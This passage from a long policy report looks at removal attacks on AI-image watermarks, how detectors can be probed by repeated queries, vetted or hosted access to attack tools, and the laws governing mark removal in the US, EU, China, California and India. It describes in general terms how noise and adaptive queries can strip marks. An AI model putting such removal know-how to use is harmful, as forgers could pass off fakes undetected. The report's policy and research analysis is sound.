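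Even with the guarantee, enough noise will destroy the mark. In one test on 100 pictures, random noise at the highest level removed 8% of the simple marks and 17% of those carrying a 512-bit message. The targeted attack removed almost the same shares, 8% and 19%, as expected from the proof.

The most important assumption is that attackers must send all their queries in one batch, before seeing any answers and before receiving the picture they want to clean. On a public website, people change a picture, check it, and change it again. Lee and Chang expect that such an adaptive attacker could probably recover the permanent secret with enough queries. They leave a proof of security against such attackers to future work and suggest limits per account, delays and monitoring for suspicious series of queries.

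The proof also doesn't cover the forger with ten copies. It limits how good each copy can be, but the forger can still test all ten and keep whichever one passes. No secret key can prevent this as long as the public gets truthful answers. The scheme would be most useful to a provider that wants to offer bulk access without revealing its key, which providers in Europe now have a reason to do.

### What the European code asks of providers

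The marking duty in the European Union's AI Act has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) presents the code as a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. Google announced in July that it was signing the code (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), and it opened its detector to everyone less than three months later. The code may have contributed to that decision, although Kohli's stated reason was to help people judge what they see.

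A provider that follows the code has to offer a way to detect its own content, in principle for free. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes one exception, which lets a provider with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs charge a reasonable fee to someone who makes an unusually large number of requests. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations must always get free access with no volume limits.

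These commitments rule out a completely private detector and make a waiting list hard to justify, so the provider can no longer rely on keeping the detector's answers secret. It can still keep the program and keys secret, and the commitments seem to allow daily limits on ordinary users.

The code also asks providers to make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) argues that companies would have to publish how their marks work, which would ruin text marks that depend on secrecy. He also expects people to keep changing a text until a free public checker no longer finds the mark.

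Goedecke is right about the checker but probably wrong about publication. According to Freshfields, providers can comply by passing queries to the right company's detector, adding a public signpost that identifies the detector to use, running a shared detection service, or using an equivalent solution. None of the three named options requires a company to reveal its key or its method. Attackers would learn from a signpost whose watermark they face, but the Erasing the Invisible contest suggests that this helps them only a little.

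Another provision could help victims of fakes. The law firm PLMJ notes that providers may let users export a detection result with a digital signature, a timestamp and an identifier for the file. Someone who checks a fake early could then prove later that it carried a mark, even if every copy still online has lost it. The code offers less help if the mark is gone before anyone checks. Tools that look for other signs of AI in stripped content remain optional, the law firm Slaughter and May says, because under the code they are not yet considered mature enough.

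Unlimited access for researchers is the commitment that matters most for testing robustness, and Google's public website cannot provide it while daily limits and a ban on bulk checks remain. Google would need a separate route, perhaps through the interface for registered organisations. An independent laboratory could then measure SynthID's error rates properly. An attacker posing as a researcher could use the same access to send the enormous batches of queries that Lee and Chang warn about, so the provider has to verify researchers' identities.

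## How does vetted access work, and where does it fail?

Providers that open their detectors to researchers, and researchers who share a removal attack with only some people, have to check who gets access. Watermark researchers have little experience with such checks beyond informal promises and LightShed's request form. Biologists have written more detailed rules because some of their AI tools could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

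### From application to expiry

The researcher first decides what to restrict. The finding is usually public already, which leaves the code, the settings and the trained models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American security nonprofit NTI, recommends tiers of access based on the tool's risk. For a removal attack, any verified researcher might get the settings, while very few people would get a finished program that works on any watermarked image.

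*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how safely AI models handle biomedical questions, keeps its riskiest prompts and the worst complete answers out of public repositories. Applicants for access should state their research purpose, intended use, plan for handling the data and institution.

Somebody then has to check these statements. A university address and a staff page will usually confirm an applicant's identity, but their purpose is harder to verify. Watermark developers could show that they have a scheme's encoder by using it to embed a message that the vetter has just chosen in a picture. This check would work for companies testing their own watermarks, but it would exclude outsiders who want to test a commercial watermark, and they are probably the people most willing to report that the watermark fails.

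Recipients also accept terms. Under the *BioDisclose* rules, they agree not to pass the material on, use it to make a model more capable, or reproduce sensitive content in public. They may get only the part their study needs. Terms for a removal attack could also limit recipients to pictures they have permission to alter and require them to delete the attack by a set date.

How the researcher logs use and ends access depends on where the tool runs. If recipients have a copy, the only record of use is whatever they keep, and the researcher can end access only by asking them to delete the files.

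### Lending the tool without handing it over

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that software is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having the file. He argues that releasing part of the information works badly for dual-use software, because users end up knowing either too little to run it or enough to do anything with it. For example, the developers of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't run the chatbot unless they found a substitute for that code online, and those who did could use it without restriction.

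Under structured access, the developer keeps the program on a server and users send it requests. OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 this way, allowing some uses, banning others and judging the rest case by case. The developer can monitor what users submit, limit how much they submit, block those who break the rules and change the rules later.

Only hosting lets a developer revoke access, because every use depends on a machine the developer controls. A copy keeps working whatever the developer decides, and its holder can pass it on. Shevlane considers, as a compromise, a copy that runs only with a time-limited licence key, but expects it to be less secure than hosting, and the developer still can't see what users do. The code that checks the key is on the user's computer, where a skilled user may be able to disable it. Even with hosting, blocking a user doesn't take back results they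 have already downloaded, and a thief could steal the program from the server.

A hosted watermark remover gives users pictures without detectable marks, which is all a forger wants. The service could instead return only scores showing whether the detector still finds the mark and how good the picture looks. But the host would then have to run the detector, which a commercial provider may not want to share.

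A better design might be for the host to supply the pictures, say a few thousand landscapes. The developer adds a watermark and sends them back. The host checks that they are still its landscapes, attacks them and returns them, and the developer runs the detector in private. This would be no use to a forger, who could only get the host's own landscapes cleaned. The design doesn't work for watermarks added during generation, because there is no finished picture to mark. The host could instead choose the prompts and reject pictures that don't match, though that check would be less reliable.

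Users could still collect enough before-and-after pictures to train an imitation of the attack, much as LightShed learned from the output of the artists' tools. Shevlane suggests quotas to prevent this copying. Quotas would also hinder defenders who need many attacked pictures to retrain a detector, as Song and colleagues did against DeMark. A defender who can't inspect the attack may not learn why a watermark failed, or whether a small change to the attack would defeat the repair.

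### How many copies are too many

Suppose that each person or laboratory holding a copy has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, whether through carelessness, theft or malice, and that leaks are independent. With *n* holders over *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^(*n* × *t*).

| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
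| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

One leak is enough to defeat the restriction, since anyone who finds the copy can make more. The 1% yearly leak rate per holder is only an illustration, and a lower rate would change the result considerably. At 0.2%, the chance of a leak from 50 holders in the first year would be only about 10%. A researcher could put a hidden identifier in each copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source, which might make holders more careful.

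Hosting replaces all these risks with the risk that somebody breaks into one server. If that risk were 5% a year, hosting would be safer than giving copies to more than five holders.

### What a check lets through

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 20 of them mean harm, and a check catches 80% of those 20 but wrongly refuses 10% of everyone else.

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm (20) | 4 | 16 |
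| Legitimate (980) | 882 | 98 |

The check reduces the share of harmful users from 2% to about 0.5%, but 86% of the people it refuses are legitimate, because nearly all applicants are.

Four harmful users among 886 may be tolerable on a hosted service, where the host can look for odd behaviour and block them. If every user gets a copy, even one harmful user is too many, because that user can post it publicly. The chance that this check stops all 20 harmful applicants is about 1%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would have to catch each one with a probability of about 99.5%, and a check that strict would probably refuse far more than 98 legitimate applicants. With 886 copies, an accidental leak would be almost certain anyway.

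Screening many people therefore makes sense only for a hosted tool. A researcher who hands out copies should give them to a few people, preferably ones whose work is easy to verify.

### What happens to people who ask

Scientists most often restrict access by stating at the end of a paper that data or code are available on request. Several teams have tested such promises by requesting the materials.

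For *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, Stodden and colleagues (2018) randomly selected 204 papers published in *Science* after the journal began requiring authors to share data and code on request. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) wrote to 1,792 authors who had promised data in papers published by BioMed Central in January 2019. For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023) posed as future doctoral students and wrote to authors in leading journals who had made the same promise. For *Data sharing statements*, Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) asked medical researchers whether they would be willing to share data, but did not request any.

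For the newest large audit, *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026) requested the scripts behind articles that used one large European survey. The survey data are public, so those asked could not cite privacy as a reason to refuse, though they had not necessarily promised to share their code.

| Study | Requests | Replied | Shared, or said they would |
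|---|---|---|---|
| Stodden and colleagues | 180 | Not given here | 36% |
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14% | 7% |
| Acciai and colleagues | 1,634 | 54% | 14% |
| Archer and colleagues | 419 | 33% | 10% |
| Krähmer and colleagues | 1,123 | 52% | 34% |

The team behind the *Science* study got material for 44% of its 204 papers, the figure usually quoted, but that includes 24 papers whose material it got without an email exchange, according to The Scientist's *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*. Some authors the team emailed refused to share with a stranger or demanded to know how the team would use the code. The team could reproduce the findings of only 26% of the 204 papers.

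Having to request access delays researchers even when the answer is yes. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, 22 of 118 authors sent some or all of the requested data, after an average of 37 days.

Most of this failure seems to come from neglect rather than caution. In the survey audit, 439 authors never answered, 92 were unreachable and 62 said they had lost the code, while few openly opposed sharing. When Krähmer and colleagues ran the code they received for 100 of the articles, it reproduced only 51% of the results exactly. A watermark researcher who wants to help defenders could easily fail them in the same ways, especially once the student who wrote the attack has left.

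Collberg and Proebsting describe a similar case from security research in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016). They believed they could defeat an analysis published at a leading security conference and asked its authors for the prototype, but nobody replied. They tried to rebuild it, but the paper used a variable it never defined. A public-records request for the code found nothing, and the university wanted $2,263.66 to search for the authors' emails. They gave up without testing the security claim.

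Collberg and Proebsting looked for the code behind 601 computing papers. One academic told them that his group had spent more time helping outsiders use its system than on its own research, so he stopped sharing it. Another respondent withheld security code because of privacy risks to the public. Collberg and Proebsting counted code as unavailable if they had to sign a licence or non-disclosure agreement to get it, so some of the code they counted as unavailable had been offered under restricted access.

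These response rates may not apply directly to vetted access, because none of the studies tested a scheme with published criteria, a deadline and staff paid to answer. Such a scheme could do much better, but small improvements to the request alone don't seem to help. In *Care to share?*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck (2023) varied the wording of the same survey-code requests and found little effect.

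### Strangers and outsiders

Informal sharing also favours people the author knows. Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, reviewed 377 requests they had sent to brain-imaging researchers. About half got a reply and 29% produced something useful. The odds of a reply were about eight times higher when the team knew the author personally, so if a stranger had a 50% chance of a reply, an acquaintance would have about an 89% chance. The effect is large enough to take seriously, although the team didn't choose its contacts at random and acquaintances may differ from strangers in other ways.

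A famous university seems to matter less than a personal connection. Acciai and colleagues randomly varied the name and university of a fictitious student requesting data, and found that the university's status had no clear effect. Authors who opened requests sent from American universities were seven percentage points less likely to reply if the student's name sounded Chinese. The main results on willingness to share the data were inconclusive.

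Formal vetting could reduce this favouritism by judging everyone on the same criteria, but it often introduces another kind by favouring people with an institutional affiliation. *BioDisclose* asks for one, and *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends institutional oversight for users of its more sensitive material. *BioTIER* adds that neighbouring fields already verify users by affiliation, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI and biosecurity. An affiliation is easy to check and gives the vetter somebody to complain to, but it is weak evidence of a person's intentions. Requiring one also excludes people such as freelance security researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source watermarks, and artists who want to test Glaze.

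A scheme could accept other evidence from these people, such as earlier published work or a referee who takes responsibility for them, although accepting referees again favors people with connections. Hosting the attack as a service helps more, because a service that attacks only its own landscape images can admit almost anyone. Users could do little to misuse it beyond trying to imitate the attack.

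### Who should do the vetting

The researchers who built the attack know it best, but they have reasons to refuse access. An applicant may be a competitor, or may want to show that the attack is weaker than the paper claims. One respondent told Collberg and Proebsting that, after a bad experience, he wanted notice before anyone compared his code with other techniques. Researchers also change jobs, and they gain nothing from answering requests.

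Universities can confirm who works for them and can discipline staff who break the terms. But they have little reason to take risks for someone else's research, and their approval can become a second barrier after the toolmaker's. *After the Award* (2026) follows one American case for 18 days. An AI company had awarded a research team access to its system, but the university required approval even for free AI products, so the lead researcher had to apply again through the IT department. The lead researcher also wrote the study, and one case can't show how common such delays are.

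Conferences already have committees of volunteers who test the code behind accepted papers. But checking whether code runs takes different skills from judging who should have it, and the volunteers are poorly placed to answer access requests for years after the conference. Their effect on openness is also doubtful. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences, which found no statistically significant improvement in whether code was available or worked after the committees were introduced.

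The watermark's provider has the money to host an attack and the strongest interest in keeping it from forgers, but it also has an interest in keeping the attack from critics. A provider that controls both the detector and the attack could turn away anyone likely to embarrass it. Shevlane considers the general objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a tool doesn't give them any say over how others use it. The second point holds for the victims of fakes, who gain no power when removers become freely available. But it doesn't help a researcher the provider has turned down, so the argument depends on someone other than the provider making the rules.

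An independent body would have the fewest conflicts of interest. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for AI trained on pathogen data, and points to the National Institutes of Health, where committees of agency employees screen requests for human genetic data. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposes a shared platform to manage access to biological design tools. Shevlane suggests a central repository where experts would decide who can use each model. A shared host would also help university groups that can't afford to run a service for years.

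Somebody would have to pay for the vetting, and governments are less likely to fund it for watermarks than for pathogens. Europe may be the best place to start, because somebody there already has to decide who counts as an independent researcher under the EU's code. The same decision could cover access to removal attacks, and the providers could share the cost without choosing which applicants get access.

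Until such a body exists, a small team can offer a limited form of hosting by hand. Collberg and Proebsting suggest that authors who can't release code could run it themselves on data a reader sends. Shevlane recounts that DeepMind did something similar early in the Covid pandemic, giving biologists its AI system's predictions of the virus's protein structures without building a service for them. A watermark team could set aside one day a month to attack test pictures that developers send in.

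### When vetted access is worth its cost

In the screening example, the check turns away 16 people who mean harm and 98 who don't, or about six legitimate users for each misuser. This is worthwhile if one misuser would do more than about six times as much harm as one legitimate user would do good. If half of the 16 can find a similar remover elsewhere or rebuild this one from the paper, the check stops only eight misusers and turns away about twelve legitimate users for each one.

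Vetted access works only if the withheld part is hard to replace, as a trained model that took months of specialist work may be. The people who need it also have to be few enough to receive copies safely, or the researcher has to host it. If a strong new attack would interest perhaps ten watermark developers, giving them copies under written terms is reasonable for a year or two. The choice is between hosting and open release for anything with hundreds of likely users, because vetted copies would soon become public despite the effort everyone put into vetting.

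The researcher also needs someone to answer requests within a stated time, even after the paper's authors have moved to other work. Without published figures on refusals, outsiders can't tell whether requests are being reviewed carefully or ignored. Finally, the restriction needs a review date, because once an equally good watermark remover is freely available, vetting delays only the people who still request access.

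## What does the law forbid researchers and toolmakers to publish?

Researchers who vet people requesting access to an attack do so voluntarily, but laws can also limit what researchers release. One of the first disputes over such a law began with watermarks in music.

### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, invited the public to break six technologies for protecting digital music. Four were audio watermarks. A player that followed SDMI's rules was meant to look for the mark and refuse to play a marked song that someone had compressed, as people did before sharing songs online.

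Contestants had about three weeks. For each watermark, they got marked and unmarked versions of one song, and only a marked version of a second. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and could use an online checker to see whether they had succeeded. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, points out that a real music pirate would have had more information. Their team, led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, defeated all four watermarks according to the checker, though people still argued about whether the altered music sounded good enough.

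SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful contestants who signed away the right to discuss their findings. The team declined the payment so that it could publish. But the music files came with a click-through agreement that limited their use to the contest, and SDMI later relied on this agreement.

The team planned to present its paper at an academic workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Earlier that month Verance, a company whose watermark was already in commercial use, asked Felten to leave out detailed measurements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001). Verance argued that the measurements added little to academic knowledge and would mostly help people get around the watermark. This request for a partial release was fairly reasonable.

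Three days later Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of the SDMI Foundation (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*). Oppenheim accepted that the team meant no harm. But he argued that SDMI had given contestants permission only to attack its sample files, so publishing the results would break the agreement and could lead to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). He urged the team to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. He sent copies of the letter to the workshop's programme chair, the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked, Princeton's general counsel and Felten's head of department.

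The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2001), the digital-rights group that represented the team, told the court that the industry had demanded drastic changes to the paper. The workshop's chair dropped the paper and a higher committee reinstated it the next day, but the team decided not to risk presenting it. On 26 April, Felten (2001) read a statement instead of giving the talk. He explained that litigation is "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain" even when the other side has a weak case.

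Felten's team and USENIX, the association that runs the USENIX Security conference, then sued the industry and the government. They asked the court to declare that they had a constitutional right to publish. The industry promised not to sue over the paper, and Craver and colleagues presented it at USENIX Security in August, nearly four months late.

On 28 November 2001 Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case, because nobody was threatening the team any more and a federal court can only decide real disputes. The team didn't appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) quotes Felten as saying he would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling" but would take the industry and the government at their word. The government had told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists trying to study access controls.

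These assurances helped Felten's team, but they gave other researchers no ruling to rely on. SDMI had delayed the team's paper without having to convince a judge that publishing it was illegal.

### A paper and a program

The dismissal also left open whether the team could publish the source code of its program that removed one of the four marks. The team's lawyers filed the code with the court under seal, and one of them told Judge Brown that the DMCA "absolutely proscribes" publishing it. The judge didn't decide the point because nobody had threatened to sue over the program.

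Judge Brown contrasted Felten's team with Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whom American authorities had arrested that summer. Sklyarov's employer had sold a program that removed copying restrictions from e-books, whereas the team wanted to inform other scientists. A jury acquitted the employer in December 2002. Neither dispute produced a ruling on removing a watermark, because SDMI's threat never led to a lawsuit against the team and the Sklyarov case was about e-books.

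On the same day that Judge Brown dismissed Felten's case, a federal appeals court in New York did rule on publishing code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is a form of speech but upheld an order against posting the program because Congress may regulate what a program does.

American courts can therefore treat a paper and a program differently, although the two often overlap. One version of the SDMI paper includes a short program that targets the same watermark as the program the lawyers had sealed.

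### Whether American copyright law covers a mark of AI origin

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans supplying tools for bypassing these access controls or measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as limits on copying. A tool is banned if its maker designed it mainly for bypassing such measures, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for bypassing them.

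Section 1202 bans removing "copyright management information", such as the author's name or the terms of use, but it doesn't ban tools for doing so. The ban applies only if the person removing the information knows, or has good reason to know, that the removal will help someone infringe copyright.

SDMI's marks arguably controlled access, because a player would refuse some songs that carried them. A defensive watermark doesn't stop anyone from opening, copying or sharing a picture, so removing it doesn't bypass any control on access or copying. The picture may also have no copyright to protect, because American law gives none to a picture made by a machine without enough human contribution. Section 1201 therefore probably doesn't apply to removing a mark of AI origin or to supplying a tool that does so. That could change if devices started refusing to open marked files, because the mark would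 then help control access.

Section 1202 fits some marks more closely. A multi-bit mark that names the owner of a picture that is partly human work could count as copyright management information. But someone who strips the mark to pass off a political fake as a photograph usually isn't helping anyone infringe copyright, and neither are researchers who remove marks from their own test pictures.

Artists who use Glaze have a better argument, because their pictures are normally copyrighted and the perturbation is meant to hinder one kind of copying. A lawyer could argue that it protects the owner's rights, which would make a program like LightShed a banned tool. The obvious reply is that the perturbation makes a copy less useful for training but doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

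### Research exemptions and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 contains permanent exemptions for research, but they are narrow. One covers people looking for flaws in encryption, who must first try in good faith to get permission. Whether they qualify also depends partly on whether they shared their findings in a way that advances knowledge or in a way that helps infringers. This exemption may not cover watermark research, because a mark hidden in a picture that anyone can open isn't obviously encryption. Another exemption covers testing the security of a computer with its owner's permission. Neither gives researchers general permission to post attack tools.

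Every three years, the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. These legalise only the act of bypassing an access control, so a researcher covered by one still may not distribute the tool used to do it.

In October 2024 the Librarian renewed the temporary exemption for security research but refused a new one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The applicants wanted to study biased, sexually explicit or infringing output, and argued that section 1201 stopped them from bypassing safeguards such as account checks. The head of the Copyright Office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change (final rule, Federal Register, 2024).

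The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had supported an exemption. It agreed that section 1201 didn't cover most of the research, but thought certain prompts might break the law. It also believed academics who described a "chilling effect" on their work.

The refusal was only a partial defeat for security researchers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for security researchers, had been asking for that clarification.

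The decision was about AI systems that companies host, so it doesn't settle the law on stripping a mark from a downloaded picture. But companies also have control over watermark research, because a provider can close a researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms of use whether or not the DMCA applies. SDMI relied partly on a click-through agreement, and Google's ban on bulk checks with its detector is the same kind of condition.

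### Two bills in Congress

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026* would deal directly with marks of AI origin. U.S. Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. In a statement from his office, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), Warner recommended the bill's "disclosure and anti-circumvention model" to the rest of the world.

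Under the bill, providers would have to put both a visible label and a machine-readable one in AI-generated content. The bill would also ban removers, in wording that closely follows the DMCA. Nobody could deliberately make a tool, or offer one to the public, if it met any of these tests:

- Its maker designed and promoted it mainly for removing or faking labels, with the intent or a substantial likelihood of deceiving people about where content came from.
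- It has little commercial or expressive use apart from removing or faking labels, and somebody promotes it for that.
- The supplier markets it for removing or faking labels, with an intent to deceive.

The second test poses the greatest risk to researchers because it doesn't mention deception. Attack code published with a paper does little except remove marks, and its download page normally describes it that way. A court might accept robustness testing as a separate use, but that testing consists of removing marks, so an opponent could argue that there is no other use.

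The bill protects research, but mainly the experiments themselves. A researcher acting in good faith may remove, add or tamper with labels to test or improve detection tools or the robustness of the labels. That exemption doesn't mention giving the attack to anyone else. Non-profit universities get a broader exemption, but they can't use it as a defence against the ban on tools.

Vetted access might avoid the ban on offering a tool "to the public". But the law also bans making the tool, so a cautious university lawyer could still object.

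Publishing a paper is legally safer than publishing code, since an explanation of an attack is hard to describe as a "technology, product, service, device". The bill also bars courts from imposing a prior restraint on protected speech, so they couldn't forbid its publication in advance. They could still award damages for a banned tool afterwards and order its destruction.

The damages are either up to $2,500 for each act, product or offer, or up to $25,000 for each violation. The bill doesn't specify how to count free downloads. At the $2,500 rate, damages for a program downloaded 1,000 times would be at most $2,500 if it counts as one offer, or $2.5 million if each download counts separately. A court could reduce or cancel the award if the person had no reason to believe they were breaking the law.

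The federal and state attorneys general could sue, and so could a provider harmed by a violation. The provider's right to sue is the most worrying part of the bill for researchers, because a company whose watermark had just failed a public test could take the tester to court. The Felten case shows that a company can achieve a lot just by threatening to sue.

The COPIED Act (U.S. Senate, *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*, 2025), an earlier bill, would put far less pressure on researchers. It would ban knowingly removing information about the origin of content to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. It would not ban tools or publication. A researcher who removes watermarks from test pictures isn't deceiving customers, so the ban wouldn't apply.

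The COPIED Act would set a stricter rule for large platforms, with an exception for research on their own security. The sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, mentions a limited exception for security research but not that only platforms get it. As of June 2026, Congress Docket (2025), a bill-tracking website, had recorded no step after the bill's introduction and referral to committee on 9 April 2025.

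### China's ban on malicious removal

China already has a ban that covers tools. It is part of the labelling measures that the internet regulator, the broadcasting regulator and the ministries of industry and public security issued in March 2025 (Mok, 2025, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*). The measures took effect on 1 September that year.

The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025, English translation) require providers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with details such as the provider's name and a reference number for the content. They encourage providers to add a digital watermark but don't require one. Article 10 forbids any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the labels, or to supply tools or services for others to do so.

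Article 10 doesn't mention papers, and the measures have no research exemption. Whether removing marks or supplying a remover is illegal therefore depends on whether it is done "maliciously", which the measures don't define. A laboratory that removes marks from its own pictures is probably safe, but someone who sells a remover to people who make fake news is not. The position of a researcher who posts code for everyone is less clear, because some users will be malicious and the measures don't specify whether the supplier has to know about them.

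An older Chinese rule has no such qualification. The "deep synthesis" provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. Their Article 18, as translated in the legal database CYRILLA, bars everyone from using "any technical means" to delete, alter or conceal a label. The 2025 measures cite these provisions as part of their legal basis and do not repeal them. Read literally, the older rule makes even a harmless robustness test illegal. Unlike the 2025 measures, it doesn't mention supplying tools.

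Privacy also gets little attention. Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, describes labelling as a way to establish who generated a piece of content, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. A dissident who removes a label to avoid being traced would depend on the authorities not judging the removal malicious.

Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws and regulations, so a researcher can't work out the cost of a mistake from the measures alone.

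### Europe, California and India

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output as robustly as is technically feasible, and professional users to disclose deepfakes. It does not ban outsiders from removing a mark, supplying a remover or publishing an attack. A business that removes a deepfake's mark and posts the deepfake without saying that it is artificial would break the disclosure duty, but the removal itself would be legal under the Act.

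Article 50's marking requirement exempts AI systems that don't substantially alter what the user puts in. A good remover that has a generative model redraw the picture would have a decent claim to this exemption, because it leaves the picture looking almost unchanged. European copyright law has bans similar to those in the DMCA, and they are just as poorly suited to marks of AI origin.

California's AI Transparency Act also concentrates on providers and doesn't cover independent researchers. Providers with more than a million monthly users must add a hidden disclosure that is hard to remove. If they license their system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking function, and they must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled the function. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars large online platforms from knowingly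 stripping origin data that meets recognised standards.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic content must add a label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata, and they may not let users remove either. This could affect a company that offers a generator and a remover on the same website. The rules aren't aimed at researchers who publish papers or post code.

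| Law | Removing a mark | Supplying a remover | Publishing a paper | Protection for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: DMCA, section 1201 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Narrow exemptions |
| US: DMCA, section 1202 | Banned if it helps infringement | Not banned | Not banned | No specific exemption |
| US: AI Labeling Act (bill) | Banned for platforms; others may not knowingly distribute unlabelled content for profit | Banned if it meets one of three tests | Probably not covered | Covers testing, but not clearly the release of tools |
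| US: COPIED Act (bill) | Banned for commercial deception, and for large platforms | Not banned | Not banned | Only for platforms' own security |
| China: 2025 measures | Banned if malicious | Banned if for malicious removal | Not mentioned | None |
| EU: AI Act | Not banned for outsiders | Not banned | Not banned | None needed for removal |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Restricted for licensees and, from 2027, large platforms | Not banned | Not banned | None needed |
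| India: 2026 rules | Services may not enable it | Restricted for services that create content | Not banned | None |

None of these laws expressly bans a paper about a removal attack. They differ most on tools, and a team with members in several countries has to consider the strictest law that applies to any of them. A Chinese co-author may have good reason to object to a code release that would be legal in Germany.

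### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments made an instructive mistake when they tried to control hacking tools through export law. About forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they extended these controls to "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data or to run somebody else's instructions. They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

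The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. Security researchers objected that they exchanged the same knowledge when they reported a flaw. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need an export licence to explain it to the company. Even a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office could count as an export under American rules.

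Wassenaar controls have never applied to information in the public domain. A researcher could therefore publish an exploit openly without a licence, but might need one to report it privately to the company that could fix it. The controls made advance disclosure and vetted access legally riskier than open release, although most people would consider open release more dangerous.

The United States proposed rules to implement the controls in May 2015. After companies and researchers submitted hundreds of mostly critical comments, the government dropped the draft and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the wording on software that operates intrusion tools, but kept the controls on spyware systems.

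A watermark remover changes a picture and doesn't break into anyone's computer, so the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software don't cover it. But lawmakers who want to ban removers could easily repeat the mistake of the 2013 controls, which were broad enough to cover legitimate security research. China's 2025 measures probably allow a researcher to send an attack privately to the watermark's provider, since doing so is hardly malicious. It also isn't an offer to the public under the AI Labeling Act, a US bill. But neither text expressly exempts it, and the US bill could still apply to the researcher for having made the tool. An exemption like the one added to Wassenaar in 2017 would protect both researchers who disclose attacks in advance and people who share attacks with each other to repair a watermark.

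## Has restricting attack tools kept them from misuse?

For more than a decade, some companies have sold attack tools only to approved customers, mostly security teams that use them to simulate break-ins. AI companies recently began restricting access to models that are good at exploiting software flaws. These cases are the best available guide to what vetting the users of a watermark remover might achieve.

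### What counts as success

A restriction can reduce the number of people who misuse a tool, delay the misuse, make it more expensive, or make it easier to find out who is responsible. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose a tool stays with its customers for three years and then leaks to every criminal who wants it. The restriction hasn't kept the number of misusers down, but it has given defenders three years to prepare, which helps if they used the time well.

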